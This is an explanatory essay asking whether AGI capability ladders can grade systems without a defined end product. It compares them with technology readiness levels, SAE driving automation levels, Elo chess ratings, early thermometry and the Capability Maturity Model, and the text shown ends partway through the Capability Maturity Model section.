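# Can a maturity ladder work without a defined end product? Technology readiness, driving automation and levels of AGI

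## What do engineering ladders and AGI ladders grade?

A maturity ladder is an ordered set of named levels that describes how far a technology has come. Engineers widely use two. Technology readiness levels (TRLs), which began at NASA, run from an observed scientific principle to a system that has worked in a real mission. The levels of driving automation from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, run from a car that a person drives unaided to one that needs no human driver anywhere. AI developers have since drawn up similar ladders for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and for superintelligence, AI that is far better than any human at most or all of them.

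An engineer who assigns a TRL knows what the finished product is for. The AGI ladders also have numbered rungs, but the top ones describe an ability without naming a mission that the finished system must perform, so it is unclear whether anyone can grade them.

### Technology readiness levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first technology readiness level (TRL) scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. Its seven levels were not formally defined until 1989, and NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s. NASA's systems engineering rule, *NPR 7123.1D*, gives each level a definition, a kind of evidence and examples.

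| TRL | What engineers have shown | One of NASA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle holds | A paper with typical data and the supporting equations |
| 2 | The principle has a possible use, still speculative | Carbon nanotube composites for light, strong space structures |
| 3 | The critical function works in early experiments | Sample solar cells in a first thermal test |
| 4 | A rough working model functions in the laboratory | A fiber-optic gyroscope that measures rotation about one axis |
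| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment | One-meter test mirrors at 30 kelvin, for a six-meter telescope |
| 6 | A prototype system works in a relevant environment | The Orion spacesuit system, with people inside the suits, in a vacuum chamber |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | The Mars Pathfinder rover on Mars |
| 8 | The finished system qualifies for flight | The Cassini and Galileo probes before launch |
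| 9 | The finished system succeeds in an actual mission | Cassini and the Hubble Space Telescope in flight |

The "relevant environment" at TRL 5 and 6 is the part of the final operating environment that stresses the new technology most, such as cold or vacuum. Peer-reviewed research is enough evidence for TRL 1, while TRL 9 requires documented results from the mission itself.

A TRL applies to a technology in a particular use. In *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)*, the European Space Agency says it rates maturity "with respect to a specific space application". NASA gives the example of the fuel cells that supplied the space shuttle with electricity. They were at TRL 9, but if an engineer had proposed a major improvement, the improved cell would have started at TRL 1 while the old design stayed at TRL 9.

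Agencies use the scale mainly to decide whether to start product development and commit large sums to it. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), written by the auditors who check federal programs for the US Congress, traces readiness assessments at NASA and the Department of Defense back to the 1990s. The Department of Energy also uses them, as do firms in aerospace, shipping, oil and gas, electronics and heavy equipment. GAO wants a critical technology to reach at least TRL 6, and preferably TRL 7, before product development starts. If the technology falls short, the program manager can pick a more mature alternative that still meets the user's needs, ask the user to change the requirements, or keep working on the technology. The first two options make sense only because a user has already said what the product must do.

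Research funders use the scale more loosely. The European Commission tracks projects in its Horizon Europe program by TRL. According to ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, most projects begin at TRL 1 to 3, and almost half reach TRL 6 to 8 by the end.

### The driving levels

The SAE levels describe how a human and an automated system divide a single task, not how mature the system is. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls this the dynamic driving task and lists six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip.

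At Level 0 the human does all of this. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the human supervises. From Level 3 upward the system performs the whole driving task, and these levels differ in what happens when it can't go on. If a Level 3 feature driving through a freeway traffic jam reaches a crash scene it can't handle, it prompts the human to take over, and the human steers around the wreck. If a Level 4 vehicle has a failure in a city center, it turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help without relying on a human.

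A Level 4 feature still works only within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, gives as examples freeway traffic jams and one particular neighborhood in good weather. A Level 5 system has no such limit and can reach any destination without a human driver. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has adopted the SAE definition of an automated driving system, which covers Levels 3 to 5, in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

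An SAE level depends on the roles that the designers gave the human and the system, whatever either does on the day. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is neglecting the role but is still the driver. SAE International describes its document as descriptive and says that it sets no requirements for driving systems. "Level 4" therefore doesn't measure how safely a car drives. Together with the operational design domain, the level is the developer's promise that the car will perform a known task in stated conditions, and other people can check whether it does.

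### What people mean by AGI and superintelligence

There is no comparable agreement about AGI. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, compares nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts. Mark Gubrud, who coined the term in a 1997 article on military technology, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term among computer scientists, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's leading chatbots were already AGI because they were general.

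Under these definitions, two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A program that did every desk job exactly as well as an ordinary employee, and never better, would count as AGI for Legg and Goertzel. It would not qualify under OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have used the word years earlier, for a much weaker program. Morris and colleagues match the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig definition to level 1 of their own ladder, Legg's to level 2, and OpenAI's most closely to level 4 out of 5.

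The meaning of "superintelligence" is no more settled. Morris and colleagues define it as a general system that "outperforms 100% of humans", which a system could achieve by being slightly better than the best person at most tasks. In common use the word suggests a much larger gap, though nobody puts a number on it. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article, Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

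In the same article, Goertzel also said that "the human level is an arbitrary point." If he is right, the human level is a convenient mark on the scale, but it does not show where the scale ends, or whether it ends.

### Ladders for AGI

Two AGI ladders have drawn most of the attention:

- Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grade systems by how well they perform compared with people and by how wide a range of tasks they cover, from "Emerging" at level 1 to "Superhuman" at level 5.
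- OpenAI's five stages are Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations.

OpenAI's stages became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported on an internal document. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeats the wording of the five stages: Chatbots can converse, Reasoners solve problems at a human level, Agents take actions, Innovators aid in invention, and the top stage is AI that can do the work of an organization. Quartz adds that Agents would act for a user over several days, and that OpenAI's leaders could change the levels after feedback from employees, investors and the board. An engineering team can also revise its requirements, but a customer usually has to agree.

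These ladders take their form at least partly from the SAE levels of driving automation. Morris and colleagues cite those levels as their precedent, arguing that they had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress in automated driving. Axios noticed the same likeness in OpenAI's stages. But the SAE committee was dividing up a specific task, driving, and could list its parts. OpenAI's stage 5 calls for a system that can do the work of an organization, without specifying which organization or how well. Doing the work of a hospital would be a very different test from doing the work of a shipping company. Axios suspected that the companies were replacing one vague term with others, since "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

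It is unclear where AGI belongs on OpenAI's ladder. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, raised that question in her headline, with the charter's definition in mind. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the higher stages describe superintelligence, although the company reportedly presented the scale as one for human-level AI. Morris and colleagues deliberately set no endpoint, because one of their six principles is to focus on the path to AGI instead. That is a reasonable way to describe progress, but it means readers shouldn't expect their top level to work like TRL 9.

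### A job to pass or fail

A star tracker is a camera that photographs the stars and works out from their pattern which way a spacecraft is pointing. For a named mission, engineers can write down how exact the answer must be, how fast the craft may be turning, and how much radiation the camera must survive and for how many years. This is a mission specification, a statement of what a system must do, under which conditions and how well. The same tracker might meet the specification for a weather satellite and fail the one for a space telescope, which has to hold its aim more steadily. NASA requires specifications to be complete, precise and verifiable, and a project that misses a threshold on one of its key performance parameters can be terminated.

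"AGI" does not refer to a specific job, so a tester cannot tell from the term where the system has to work, for whom, or how many mistakes the user will tolerate.

Some people have proposed specific tasks as tests for AI. Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months, as a test of what he calls artificial capable intelligence. Gary Marcus listed five tasks for AGI, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. A system can pass or fail these tests, but a pass may show only that it can do the task tested. Morris and colleagues consider Suleyman's test narrower than OpenAI's definition of AGI. They also doubt that passing Marcus's tasks would be sufficient for AGI, although failing some of them might count against it.

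How much this damages the AGI ladders depends on what someone wants from them. Arguments about "grading" AI tend to mix three questions:

1. Can anyone put systems in order, so that one stands above another?
2. Can anyone declare that a system has reached a rung?
3. Can anyone state how far it is to the top?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Scores on a mathematics exam can rank two language models on that exam even if nobody knows what a perfect mathematician would be. Declaring a rung reached also requires a threshold and a test that settles whether the system has crossed it. Measuring the remaining distance is harder still, and TRLs allow it only in part. Engineers working on a technology at TRL 6 know which demonstrations lie ahead, so they can list the remaining work, but they cannot tell from the level alone how long it will take. NASA quotes one of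 its managers calling the rise of the chevron, a saw-toothed edge that makes jet engines quieter, "almost meteoric", and that took about seven years. GAO also cautions that a readiness assessment does not measure whether a project will meet its cost and schedule goals.

AI companies have moved between these questions without much notice. At the July 2024 meeting where OpenAI's leaders placed their systems on level 1, they also told staff that the company was "on the cusp" of level 2, which describes how close the next level was. Musser reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that, with its new Astra model, AGI may have arrived or become imminent. That statement leaves open whether a system has reached the rung, or none has and the company is estimating how far away it is.

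## How specific are the targets at the top of the engineering ladders?

The contrast between engineering ladders and AGI ladders depends on the engineering ones leading to a specified target. TRL 9 has such a target, but it comes from whoever plans the mission rather than from the scale. SAE Level 5 is a weaker case because it specifies the task exactly but sets the task's limits by what a human driver can manage.

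### TRL 9 needs a mission

The National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) reprints NASA's definition of TRL 9: "Actual system flight proven through successful mission operations." The exit criterion, the evidence an assessor has to see, is "Documented mission operational results," which ground tests can't supply. For TRL 8, NASA accepts documented tests that confirm the engineers' predictions, so a finished spacecraft on the launch pad can be at TRL 8 but not at TRL 9.

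ISO's international standard, *Space systems — Definition of the Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* (2013), ties the whole scale to a use. It covers an element, anything from a component to a complete system, that is "intended to be used in a mission". The element reaches TRL 9 when its makers can repeat its design, manufacture, testing and operation, and it meets its performance requirements in its actual operating environment. If a team gets an element right by chance and is unlikely to be able to build another on schedule, ISO does not consider the technology mature, even if that one example meets every requirement.

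The TRL scale introduces a mission's requirements gradually. ISO's examples of TRL 1 include Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 and the discovery of a giant virus that infects single-celled sea creatures, and neither came with a list of performance requirements. In ECSS's *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), a handbook from the body that writes common standards for European space projects, the requirements are only general up to TRL 4 and preliminary at TRL 5. They become binding at TRL 6, and from that level upward the customer and the supplier must have agreed on them.

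A technology can therefore climb about half the ladder without a particular customer. ECSS describes research programs developing technologies up to the middle levels and projects then taking some of them the rest of the way. Others stop at TRL 4 or below because no project needs them. Engineers sometimes call the levels around that point the "valley of death".

NASA's technology readiness scale was originally meant to grade work that had no mission yet. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces its history through policy papers. For years, the needs of large programs such as Apollo and the Space Shuttle drove all of NASA's technology development. In 1989, Sadin and two colleagues at NASA headquarters proposed developing some technologies before any program needed them. These technologies couldn't be proven on a mission, so NASA needed another way to judge their progress. The top level of their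 seven-level scale, "System adequacy validated in space", specifies an environment but no mission. John Mankins, also at NASA, later added two levels, ending in successful mission operations.

NASA once had a readiness scale whose top level mentioned no mission, but the 1989 paper also had a separate rule about when a component could fly. Electronic circuits could fly after ground tests in a simulated environment, at Level 5, while propulsion systems needed at least Level 6 and preferably Level 7. Managers still had to know what a component was for before they could say which level was high enough.

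An upgrade is rated separately from the system it goes into. *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* (2008), the National Research Council's adaptation of a 1995 white paper by Mankins, gives the example of a new engine for a reusable launch vehicle. The engine "would start over at the appropriate level", no matter how often the vehicle has flown. But Mankins counted small fixes in the first month or so after launch as part of TRL 9.

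### How a flight-proven part loses its rating

A part's TRL can also drop when the part itself hasn't changed. ECSS describes a TRL as "not intrinsic to a technology", and a part at TRL 9 in one application may fall as far as TRL 4 in another.

Take the star tracker again, and suppose that one model has flown for years on weather satellites and that its supplier now offers it to other projects. Under the ECSS rules for reuse, the ratings would come out roughly like this:

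| New use of the tracker | What has changed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Another weather satellite in the same orbit | Nothing | TRL 9 |
| A satellite with a rougher launch but the same conditions in orbit | The operating environment, but not the part of it that stresses the tracker most | TRL 5 or 6 |
| A probe to Jupiter, with far more radiation | The conditions that stress the tracker most | TRL 4 at best |
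| Another weather satellite, with a new sensor chip because the old one is out of production | The tracker itself | None until a new assessment, then probably TRL 4 or 5 |

The tracker bound for Jupiter is the same model, built on the same production line, and that model has flown for years. But nobody has shown that it can determine its orientation while charged particles from Jupiter's radiation belts are hitting its sensor. Under ECSS, its readiness level therefore drops to that of a working model in a laboratory.

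The level depends partly on which rule the assessor applies. Another ECSS table puts an unmodified product back at TRL 6 if the new project requires harsher or simply different tests. That would place the Jupiter tracker two levels higher than the first rule does, but under either rule it is no longer at TRL 9. Under a similar ISO provision, a part that moves to a different system keeps its level only if engineers can show that the new environment and connections are no more demanding than the old ones.

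Software can lose its rating in the same way. If engineers change the source code of a proven program to suit a new mission, ECSS withdraws the program's level and expects a reassessment to give about TRL 4 or 5. A rating can also lapse with time, and ISO mentions technologies that depended on the unique skills of one organization, which then closed.

Flying a technology in space doesn't automatically qualify it for TRL 6 or 7. ECSS warns that student projects, such as small educational satellites, will probably not produce the evidence these levels require. The technology would need further verification before a commercial or government mission could use it.

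"TRL 9" therefore means little unless the mission is specified. It also helps to know which organization's scale is being used. In ECSS's reading, ISO's TRL 7 corresponds to TRL 6 on NASA's 1995 scale, and ISO dropped NASA's TRL 7, a prototype demonstration in space.

### The European Union's looser wording

Most research outside the space industry has no mission, but the European Union adopted the technology readiness scale across its publicly funded research, from nanotechnology to information technology. It therefore needed wording that would suit a battery as well as a satellite. Its Horizon 2020 program dropped the words "flight" and "mission" and defined TRL 9 as "actual system proven in operational environment", with a note that this could mean competitive manufacturing or space. The definition doesn't specify whose operation counts or how well the system has to perform.

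Héder argues that the scale became less concrete as it spread, and that the EU adopted the levels without the practices that had made them useful. One was the rule about which components could fly at which level. Another was the overlap between NASA's programs. The basic programs covered Levels 1 to 4 and the more focused ones Levels 3 to 7, so a technology could move from one to the other during Levels 3 and 4. The EU instead drew strict boundaries between types of project.

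The EU also neglected costs. Mankins expected costs to multiply at almost every step from TRL 3 to TRL 8, whereas European documents either omitted them or assumed a gentle rise. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who found in 2008 that most of the company's projects had committed less than 10% of their total funds when they reached TRL 6. Treating TRL 6 as two-thirds of the way to TRL 9 would therefore greatly underestimate the remaining cost.

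NASA could compare technologies across its inventory because one organization assessed them all in the same way. EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, tells its users that they declare the level themselves and that it may differ between sectors. A sector can tie a level to a definite event that outsiders can check. In EURAXESS's pharmaceutical example, TRL 5 corresponds to an investigational new drug application, the request to a regulator to begin testing a drug in people. But the European Commission's guidance for its 2014–2015 health calls acknowledged that the health sector didn't commonly use TRLs, and the topics didn't mention them.

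*The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool*, a paper from the European research organizations' association EARTO, criticizes the scale for leaving out the feedback that is normal in innovation and calls for a version adapted to EU funding.

Héder predicted that without guides for each discipline, the levels would become "a source of confusion and a subject of abuse" in the competition for grants. He had no data on whether the looser scale had led to worse funding decisions, because he worked only from public documents and hardly any projects under the new rules had finished when he wrote. But applicants who assess their own technology have an incentive to rate it at TRL 6 if a grant requires that level.

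Jeremy Straub worried, conversely, that the scale stops too early. In 2015 he proposed a TRL 10, which a technology would reach through extended operation. One successful mission is enough for TRL 9, so a part that has flown once has the same rating as one that has flown fifty times, and an engineer choosing between them would want to know the difference. If Straub is right, even the space scale has no natural end. His tenth level would still depend on a record in a particular use, however, so fifty flights on weather satellites would not qualify the star tracker for a mission to Jupiter.

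### What SAE Level 5 requires

The April 2021 edition of the driving levels is still current. SAE International and ISO also publish it under a joint number, with only minor editorial differences. They began work on a successor in August 2023.

In that edition, SAE International defines Level 5 as the "sustained and unconditional" performance of the entire driving task, including the response when something fails. The word "unconditional" is qualified, because the system only has to be able to drive "within its region of the world", on roads and in conditions that "a typically skilled human driver" could reasonably handle in an ordinary vehicle. The 2018 edition used a shorter phrase, "all driver-manageable road conditions".

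A designer can't exclude rain, darkness or a difficult part of town and still claim Level 5. But the car doesn't have to cope with a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice. It may pull over and wait for conditions to improve, as a sensible driver would. A company may also keep a Level 5 car inside the United States because of Canadian or Mexican law, or because it has no business case for expanding there. SAE International concedes that the Level 5 requirement, taken literally, might be impossible to meet.

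Other standards define Level 5 less carefully. *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an ISO specification for operational design domains, describes the Level 5 domain as "unlimited", with operation possible everywhere.

Level 5 therefore has a bounded task, the dynamic driving task with its six parts, but its limits are those of an imagined driver. People will disagree about how skilled that driver is and which roads are reasonable to attempt. Someone from northern Norway and someone from Florida would probably judge a snowy mountain pass differently. The reference to a region only partly helps, since one region can contain both mountain passes and beaches.

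The committee had a practical reason to end its scale at what a human driver can do, which is a sensible limit when the aim is to substitute for a driver. For someone who can't drive, a Level 4 car that stays in one city center can make only some of the trips a driver could, while a Level 5 car could make all of them.

SAE International says that nobody can specify a complete set of tests to verify a driving automation feature's level, including Level 5. The manufacturer assigns the level, based on how it meant the feature to work. A Level 5 car doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 if it comes to a particular road it can't drive. A Level 4 prototype likewise keeps its level while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene.

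Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who have interviewed developers of these cars, dispute that last point in Technology and Society. They argue that a prototype that needs a backup driver for safety is at most Level 3 in practice, and that calling it Level 4 hides the risks of a sudden handover to a human. Their view is hard to defend as a reading of the SAE text, because the committee expressly bases the level on the design and not on the test arrangements, but it is more useful to a pedestrian crossing in front of the prototype.

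SAE International also calls its levels, the best-known model for the AGI ladders, "nominal, rather than ordinal". They name different arrangements and don't rank cars by quality, so by SAE's own account they aren't really a ladder. Level 4 isn't better than Level 3, and there is no Level 2.5. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers. A Level 3 feature that has to handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to engineer.

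Stayton and Stilgoe reply that people don't understand numbered categories this way, and have often treated Level 5 as the self-evident final goal. In 2013 the US road-safety agency's scale still ended at Level 4, "full automation". A German expert group defined full automation as a system that could detect its own limits and return to a safe state. The SAE committee largely adopted the German scheme and added an unconditional level, Level 5, above it.

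### Waymo below the top rung

Stayton and Stilgoe call Level 5 "utopian". They argue that every real system works within constraints, so a category for an unconditional system makes no sense, and that a car that can handle Phoenix could not cope in Rome or New Delhi. The SAE definition partly avoids this objection because it doesn't require a car built for North America to handle Rome. The car would still have to drive on every road in its region that an ordinary driver could manage, which includes far more than the roads of Phoenix.

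Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has built a large service without reaching Level 5. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, told technology conferences in 2017 that "fully self-driving cars are here". A year later he told a *Wall Street Journal* panel that he wasn't sure anyone would ever achieve Level 5 and that it was "sort of silly that we think about it".

By mid-November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* They were not carrying passengers on freeways. California had barred them from its freeways on November 11, after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

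A typically skilled driver can manage a construction closure, so these cars failed at something Level 5 requires. Yet in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A service can be much safer than human drivers and still be far from Level 5, because the level depends on where a car can drive without human help, and the crash figures cover only the places where Waymo's cars operated.

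Waymo also shows that a ladder can be useful for years while no system reaches its top level. That level probably contributed little to the ladder's usefulness, since the company's own chief executive thought it silly. A developer can work toward a Level 4 service in particular cities and on particular types of road, check whether the cars perform well there, and then widen the conditions. California could likewise remove freeways from the service while the city rides continued. Stayton and Stilgoe make a similar point about trains. London's Victoria line has run as an automated system since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no onboard drivers since it opened in 1987, both within tightly controlled surroundings.

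### How much of the contrast with AGI survives

TRL 9 is a more specific target than the top of an AGI ladder, but only once someone has defined the mission. The nine levels don't name one, so the customer and the supplier have to specify it before anyone can assign the upper levels. If nobody does, as the EU's wording permits, the top of the TRL scale begins to resemble the top of an AGI ladder, a general phrase that developers apply to their own work. A customer who can refuse the product prevents this, whereas the number of levels and the neatness of their definitions do not.

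The contrast with AGI is weaker for Level 5, because both take their standard from human ability and SAE International admits that no set of tests can confirm the driving levels. But driving is one task with a short list of parts, and nobody has an agreed list for "most cognitive tasks". Stopping at a closed road, for example, is clearly part of driving. If a company claimed Level 5, other people could therefore look for ordinary roads where its cars failed. Under the SAE rules, one such road would not automatically disqualify the car from Level 5, but many would make the claim very hard to defend.

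## Does grading require an end point?

Many useful scales have no defined top, and a ladder for grading technologies needs one only if it measures how close they are to a finished state. A cook has to know what a ripe tomato is like to judge which of two tomatoes is riper, but a kitchen scale can show which is heavier even if nobody knows how heavy a tomato can grow.

Grading requires a way to compare two things, reference points that others can reproduce, and a rule that turns the comparison into a number or a level. A two-pan balance provides all three without reference to the heaviest possible object. The pans compare the object with standard weights, which are the reference points, and adding up the weights that balance it gives the number.

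### What a rung number permits

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed when they finished, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale the committee had debated, proposed a way to resolve the disagreement in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales into four types by what someone can establish about the things on them.

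| Type of scale | What someone must be able to establish | Example | What levels 4 and 2 would then mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Numbers on football shirts | Level 4 differs from level 2 |
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Hardness of minerals | Level 4 is above level 2 |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Level 4 is as far above level 3 as level 3 is above level 2 |
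| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | Length and weight | Level 4 is twice level 2 |

SAE International calls its driving levels nominal, whereas TRLs are ordinal. A technology at TRL 6 has passed more demonstrations than one at TRL 3, but the definitions don't make the steps between levels equal.

That rules out some arithmetic, such as averaging. Suppose satellite design A has two new parts, at TRL 3 and TRL 9, and design B has two at TRL 5 and TRL 6. A's average is 6 and B's is 5.5, so A seems to be ahead. But NASA could have numbered its lowest three levels −1, 0 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 3 without changing the order of any technologies. A's average would then be 5, and B would be ahead. Because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, the averages don't show which satellite is closer to launch.

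Stevens accepted that psychologists often got useful results by averaging ordinal scores, and asked them to be careful. Some statisticians reject his types altogether as a guide to which calculations to allow. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that software designers who rely on them ignore the original criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. But that dispute is about statistics, and it doesn't make the rungs of a ladder evenly spaced.

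None of Stevens's four types of scale requires a top. People can use a ruler, for example, without knowing the greatest possible length. A ratio scale does need a bottom, a true zero, but Stevens noted that even this may be out of reach, as with absolute temperature.

### A scale that no one has to finish

Chess ratings measure distance much more precisely than any maturity ladder, and they have no top level. Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the US Chess Federation's rating committee, began developing the system in 1959, and the world federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. It converts a difference in rating into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) gives the current formula. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's, it comes to:

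expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should score about 7.6 points in ten games. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so it gives the same prediction for 1400 against 1200 as for 2800 against 2600.

After each event, the federation compares a player's actual score with the expected one and adds or subtracts points in proportion to the difference. An established FIDE player rated below 2400 has an expected score of 0.24 against someone rated 200 points higher. If the player wins, which scores 1, FIDE multiplies the difference of 0.76 by 20 and adds about 15 points to the player's rating.

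Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, cites Stevens and classes his own system as an interval scale, which he calls "open-ended". He based the unit on how much an individual's play varies from day to day. He set 200 points as one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of a player's performances fall within 200 points of their average. Following tradition, he took 2000 as the upper level for a strong club player and arranged the other categories above and below it, but he said that other numbers would have worked too.

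No finite rating lead gives an expected score of exactly 1. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A player who wins every game has shown only that their rating is well above their opponents'. In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) calls the rating difference for a perfect score indeterminate and enters a notional 800 points. Organizers need stronger opponents to find out how good such a player is, but they don't need a description of perfect chess.

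The scale could therefore still rate chess programs when they overtook people. The University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) put the strongest programs above 3600, while only 13 people have ever reached 2800 on FIDE's list. The comparison is loose because the programs mostly play each other, and only games between people and programs can link the two sets of ratings.

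Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the formula against real games. It was largely accurate in about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2000, apart from the advantage of moving first, which was worth about 35 points. Players facing much stronger opponents did slightly better than predicted. But in nearly 100,000 games between programs rated from 2901 to 3496, the weaker program did slightly worse than predicted. The figure of 0.76 is therefore a good approximation across the scale, but not exact.

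Berg also found that equally rated programs drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. If the best programs come to draw every game against each other, results will no longer rank them. Chess will then have reached something like an upper limit, after players have used the ratings for decades.

The lack of fixed points has caused more trouble for chess ratings than the lack of a maximum. A 1500 player today may be weaker than a 1500 player was twenty years ago, and nobody can repeat a standard performance to check. By 2023, results no longer matched FIDE's table, mainly among players below 2000. The pandemic had made this worse because young players kept improving online while most of the in-person games that count for ratings had stopped.

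On March 1, 2024, FIDE raised every rating between 1000 and 2000 (*New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). According to the Buffalo notes, a player at 1000 went to 1400 and a player at 1500 went to 1700. The gap between those two shrank from 500 points to 300, which lowered the stronger player's expected score from 95% to 85%, although nobody's playing strength had changed.

The notes also describe a check from outside the rating system, based on how often players choose the move that a strong program ranks first. In games from the second half of 2024, that share rose with rating in almost a straight line, as it should if the ratings measure skill evenly. But the severity of players' mistakes, plotted against rating, still followed a curve below 1800.

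### Temperature before the theory of heat

Temperature, unlike chess, has fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, such as ice melting. People measured temperature long before they had a full theory of it. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that he couldn't tell what the degrees on thermometers meant, because each workman kept his own standard. Fixed points were the remedy, and *Inventing temperature* (Chang, 2004) begins its history of the subject with them. Scientists still had to establish when boiling water was a dependable reference, because water can get hotter than its boiling point without boiling.

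Two fixed points allowed instrument makers to mark 0 and 100 on a thermometer and divide the space between them equally, but that did not settle what the degrees in between meant. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book, reproduces a comparison of thermometers filled with different liquids. They all gave the same readings at 0 and 100, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

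To find out which liquid expanded evenly, scientists would have had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which they could measure only with the thermometers themselves. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. But in the comparison of the three liquids, the readings were in the same order and differed only in their spacing. In Stevens's terms, scientists had a reproducible ordinal scale before they could justify an interval one.

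Furnaces were already much hotter than boiling water, and winters in many places were colder than melting ice, so neither fixed point marked a limit of temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale in 1848, about a century after Celsius proposed his. It gave temperature a theoretical minimum, but thermometers have never depended on a maximum.

If two laboratories could each run the same demonstration and agree on whether a system had passed, that demonstration would be a technology ladder's nearest equivalent of a fixed point. It could be placed at any level of the ladder.

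### What "maturity" adds

Unlike weight or temperature, maturity can only increase toward a finished state. Mettler (2011), in *Maturity assessment models*, takes the word to imply progress from an initial state to "a desired or normally occurring end stage". A ripe tomato has reached a normally occurring end stage, while a star tracker at TRL 9 has reached one that the mission's planners desired.

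Mettler, an information systems researcher who has built a maturity model, argues that new technologies are hard to grade. Until a field settles on a standard design, nobody can be confident what the levels should be, and advice on how to move up them is close to speculation. Claims about the final level probably go untested, because no person or firm has reached it. Once the field has settled, the levels are clear, but there may be so little left to improve that an assessment feels like bureaucracy.

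Early ladders are risky when they use or imply the word "maturity", because rating maturity involves a forecast of the finished technology. Someone can say that one prototype airship carries more than another without knowing what airships will eventually be for, but calling the better one "60% mature" also predicts how airships will turn out.

*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) defines the capability of a software process as the range of results that people can expect from following it. Performance is what a project actually achieves. Maturity is the extent to which the organization has defined, managed, measured and controlled the process and made it effective.

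Suppose two firms perform equally well, each delivering ten payroll programs within a week of the deadline. Firm A relies on one brilliant manager, while Firm B has a documented process that all its staff know how to follow. Firm B's process is more mature, and the firm should still be able to deliver on time after its best manager leaves.

### A top level with no product

The Capability Maturity Model is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a ladder needs an end product. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in 1986, after the US government asked for a way to assess its software contractors. Paulk and colleagues describe its five levels as an ordinal scale:

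- **Initial:** projects succeed or fail depending on the individuals working on them.
- **Repeatable:** managers track cost and schedule, and can repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
- **Defined:** all projects use a version of one documented process.
- **Managed:** the organization measures its process and products and keeps the results within numerical limits.
- **Optimizing:** it uses those measurements to keep improving the process, for example by tracing the causes of defects and trying out new tools.

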